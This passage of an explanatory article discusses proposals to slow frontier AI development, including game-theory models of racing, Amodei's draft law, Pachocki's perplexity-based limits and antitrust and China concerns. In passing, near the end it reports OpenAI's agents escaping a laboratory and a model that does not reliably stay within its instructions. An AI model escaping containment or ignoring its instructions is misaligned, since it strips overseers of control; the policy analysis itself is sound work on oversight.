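The 18 months are an assumption taken, like the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If racing took 36 months, the common rule would lengthen the period to 84 months. Gan's paper is a preprint, as is Fudenberg and Koh's, and neither estimates what real companies would do.

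A rule that delayed the end point by at most 12 months would be closer to what politicians might accept. In the simulation, it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. One careful company achieves much less by slowing down alone:

| Computing the careful company spends on capability research | What its two rivals then spend | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to match the careful company |
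|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Gan finds that when one careful company adopts a limit alone, its rivals slow down a little, but the limit achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of what it would if it bound everyone. Gan also concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary promise to go slowly, because each could gain by breaking it.

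Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan about voluntary pacing, largely because the companies in their model can retaliate. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't punish a rival's cheating by speeding up later. Real companies can change speed, but they can retaliate only if they discover the cheating in time.

### What if companies shared everything?

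Companies in Gan's model would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would be rewarded for moving faster. Each company's research would also advance all three and add to a danger they share, so each would take the whole danger into account.

Real publication falls well short of this. A company can keep a head start by publishing late, and it can hold back its best findings. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal everything about how the developer trained it. Shared findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. Gan's result depends on every competitor getting the kind of information that Anthropic cut from METR's report.

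Gan also finds that the White House Accord of September 2026 does not slow the race, because it requires safety controls and audits but lets each company choose its speed. Audits could still reduce the danger, but if they made safety research more productive, companies would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

This finding follows almost directly from the set-up, in which only a change in the rewards for speed can slow a company down. A real audit might find a fault that takes months to fix, but the accord does not require a company to wait for the auditor before going ahead, so Gan is probably right that it would have little direct effect on speed.

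### From a letter to a draft law

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed a pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The idea gained much wider support in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. thezvi describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, so people could sign it without agreeing that it was time to slow down.

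On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and argued that no developer should keep scaling up at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing six days later. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman said the shift towards safety would be worth the cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

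In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
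- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as banks do for their supervisors.
- The wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to develop the next one would become compulsory, except for safety work. An agency could extend it.
- No company could train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

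Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to a talking tree that needs a whole day to say hello. An agency could at least change a threshold without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would stop each model from speeding up the next before people had studied it. If a company produced a much more capable model every six months and the wait held up all its research, each generation would take eight or nine months. The real delay would be shorter, since the company could keep using its older models.

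A company might still be tempted to skip the wait. Under Gan's formula, a secret 90-day head start would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 38 per cent. Embedded evaluators could catch the company doing this, because they would be there when its staff started using the new model.

Zvi supports most of this outline but doubts that it would have enough force. He worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfied the law but revealed little. He says Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and another that it takes more seriously. A regulator that could block a model would have more influence than one that could only read reports, as long as it was willing to block a large company's model.

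### A limit based on predicting text

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a shared capability limit and on how well they must understand and monitor AI before anyone crosses it. He warned that, as early as 2027, AI could speed up its own development and outpace improvements in monitoring. But he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

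The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better predictions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures on a logarithmic version of the scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki says that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. He also argues that perplexity has remained a reliable measure, while benchmarks have gone out of date within months.

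This shared limit resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since companies could advance only as monitoring improved. However, scores from different companies are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text, and none of the models has seen it in training. Perplexity could also miss some progress. OpenAI made o1 much better at mathematics than GPT-4o by training it to reason for longer, and a test of text prediction might show little of that improvement. Pachocki's limit would include "other measurements", which might capture such gains.

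Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate frontier models and challenge the safety case for each one by the time they first use it. He presented this as a way to carry out the White House Accord, whose signatories had agreed to set safety standards together.

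Altman and Brockman then turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's statement of 30 November, which Delo.ua's *Творець ChatGPT закликав сповільнити розвиток штучного інтелекту* summarises. First, developers should accept flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, because people might be unable to control a vastly smarter system even if it were perfectly ethical. Second, they should move to each new level only after confirming that they have reliable safeguards. A common standard would keep careful companies from losing out. The statement says it would be better never to create superintelligence than to let humanity lose control of its future.

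Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. People familiar with the plan said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Who would catch a cheat?

| Proposal | What someone would verify | Who would do it | What happens to a defector |
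|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet; the signatories want tools for pacing | Not settled | Nothing |
| Amodei's first essay | Safety practices, incidents and the development of new models | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators could report it; no fixed penalty |
| Amodei's proposed law | Risk assessments, test results, the waiting period and capability thresholds | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |
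| Pachocki's limits | Perplexity, other measurements and progress in monitoring | Apparently not specified | Apparently no penalty |
| Altman and Brockman's statement | Safeguards before each new level of capability | Apparently not specified | Apparently no penalty |
| Planned standards body | Standards that the companies have yet to announce | Presumably the body itself | Not announced |

A voluntary limit can work without a fine if rivals notice a breach quickly and respond by speeding up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Pachocki's limits would therefore require a way to check each company's unreleased models. OpenAI's measurements of its own models are a start, but rivals would have to trust them. Embedded evaluators could measure perplexity themselves, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given them the full access it promised.

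Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that refused could endanger the public.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers lose out. In the example above, with λ at 0.10, each company is worth 50% more if both slow down. That gain makes pacing last, but it could also make pacing look like a cartel.

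Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman told employees OpenAI might slow down and try to coordinate with other developers, but any industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges.

An agreement would not necessarily be illegal. According to Gan, the US Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and work on standards under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Gan suggests separating limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption for such limits would be harmless. He also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

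This objection seems to apply more to the planned standards body than to Amodei's law, since the body's members would be competitors acting without government oversight. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 90 days, the companies would not need a private agreement. A company can also slow down alone and announce it, as Anthropic did, and hope that others follow.

### China and the White House

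An agreement among American companies to slow down could let Chinese companies catch up. If China's developers were six months behind and kept advancing at the current American pace while American developers dropped to half that pace, the American lead would last a year. If the lead were 12 months, the top of Amodei's range, it would last two years.

Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. Zvi agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He would go further, because he thinks China would find it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up.

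These controls make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also make an agreement with China less likely. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says the Chinese response dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China has some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead.

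Trump rejected the slowdown in order to win the race and still opposes broad restrictions, although The Straits Times expects the incoming Democratic Congress to challenge him. Because he can veto a bill, Amodei's law would probably need his agreement or support from many Republicans. Trump's objection also depends on the winner being able to control what it had built, which Amodei and Pachocki doubt.

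Zuckerberg's objection to a joint slowdown may matter less at first, because Meta was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind can race without adding to the danger, because the leader sets the level of risk. A refusal by Meta would become a serious problem once Meta caught up, or if it published a model that let others catch up.

### Is pacing a way to hold back competitors?

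Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion article, argues that Amodei's rules would hand control of AI to evaluators with personal or financial ties to Anthropic. It repeats a joke that his essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". Freedom Bunker reports a broader complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He says Amodei would let officials shut down AI but doesn't explain who would control those officials. He also says that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out.

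The ties between Anthropic and the evaluators are a good reason to have agencies choose evaluators and to ban conflicts of interest, though they do not prove that Anthropic controls the evaluators.

Whether pacing helps the leaders depends on the rule. Expensive licences and audits would be hardest on newcomers, although Amodei would exempt smaller companies. A capability limit would stop the leader first and let its rivals catch up, so Pachocki's limits would be a strange choice if Anthropic and OpenAI only wanted to protect their leads. But the companies could protect their leads if they set the limits just above their own best models, so an independent agency would have to choose the limits.

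Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* finds a different conflict of interest in Anthropic's computing contracts. It puts these at $518 billion or more, citing reports from before the company published its prospectus, and says that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 per cent of them. Such commitments give a company a strong incentive not to pause. Pacing would be easier to afford, since companies under the common rule in Gan's simulation use almost 95 per cent of their computing to serve customers.

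### Slow down, stop or continue?

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think pacing is too weak and have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei's law would let companies build such a system eventually, as long as they waited between models and passed the tests.

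The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes a position between the two, arguing that the US government could require American companies to slow down today with little preparation. The first of its four options is a compulsory temporary pause in improving frontier models, including those companies use only internally. This pause would be easier to check than a limit on research speed, but it would block harmless work.

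Others would let development continue and slow only the release of new models. Observer compares this with medicine, where laboratories may develop dangerous compounds but cannot sell a drug until it passes safety tests. The comparison fails if an AI model can escape the laboratory before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He also warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. The argument works best for models that developers can control. A more capable model that, like GPT-6.1 Astra, does not reliably stay within its instructions could add to the threat it was supposed to counter.

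A worldwide ban that everyone could verify would address Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first, but not his other reasons for refusing to stop. Zvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, he disagrees with Casar and Sanders mainly about whether a ban is achievable; otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.
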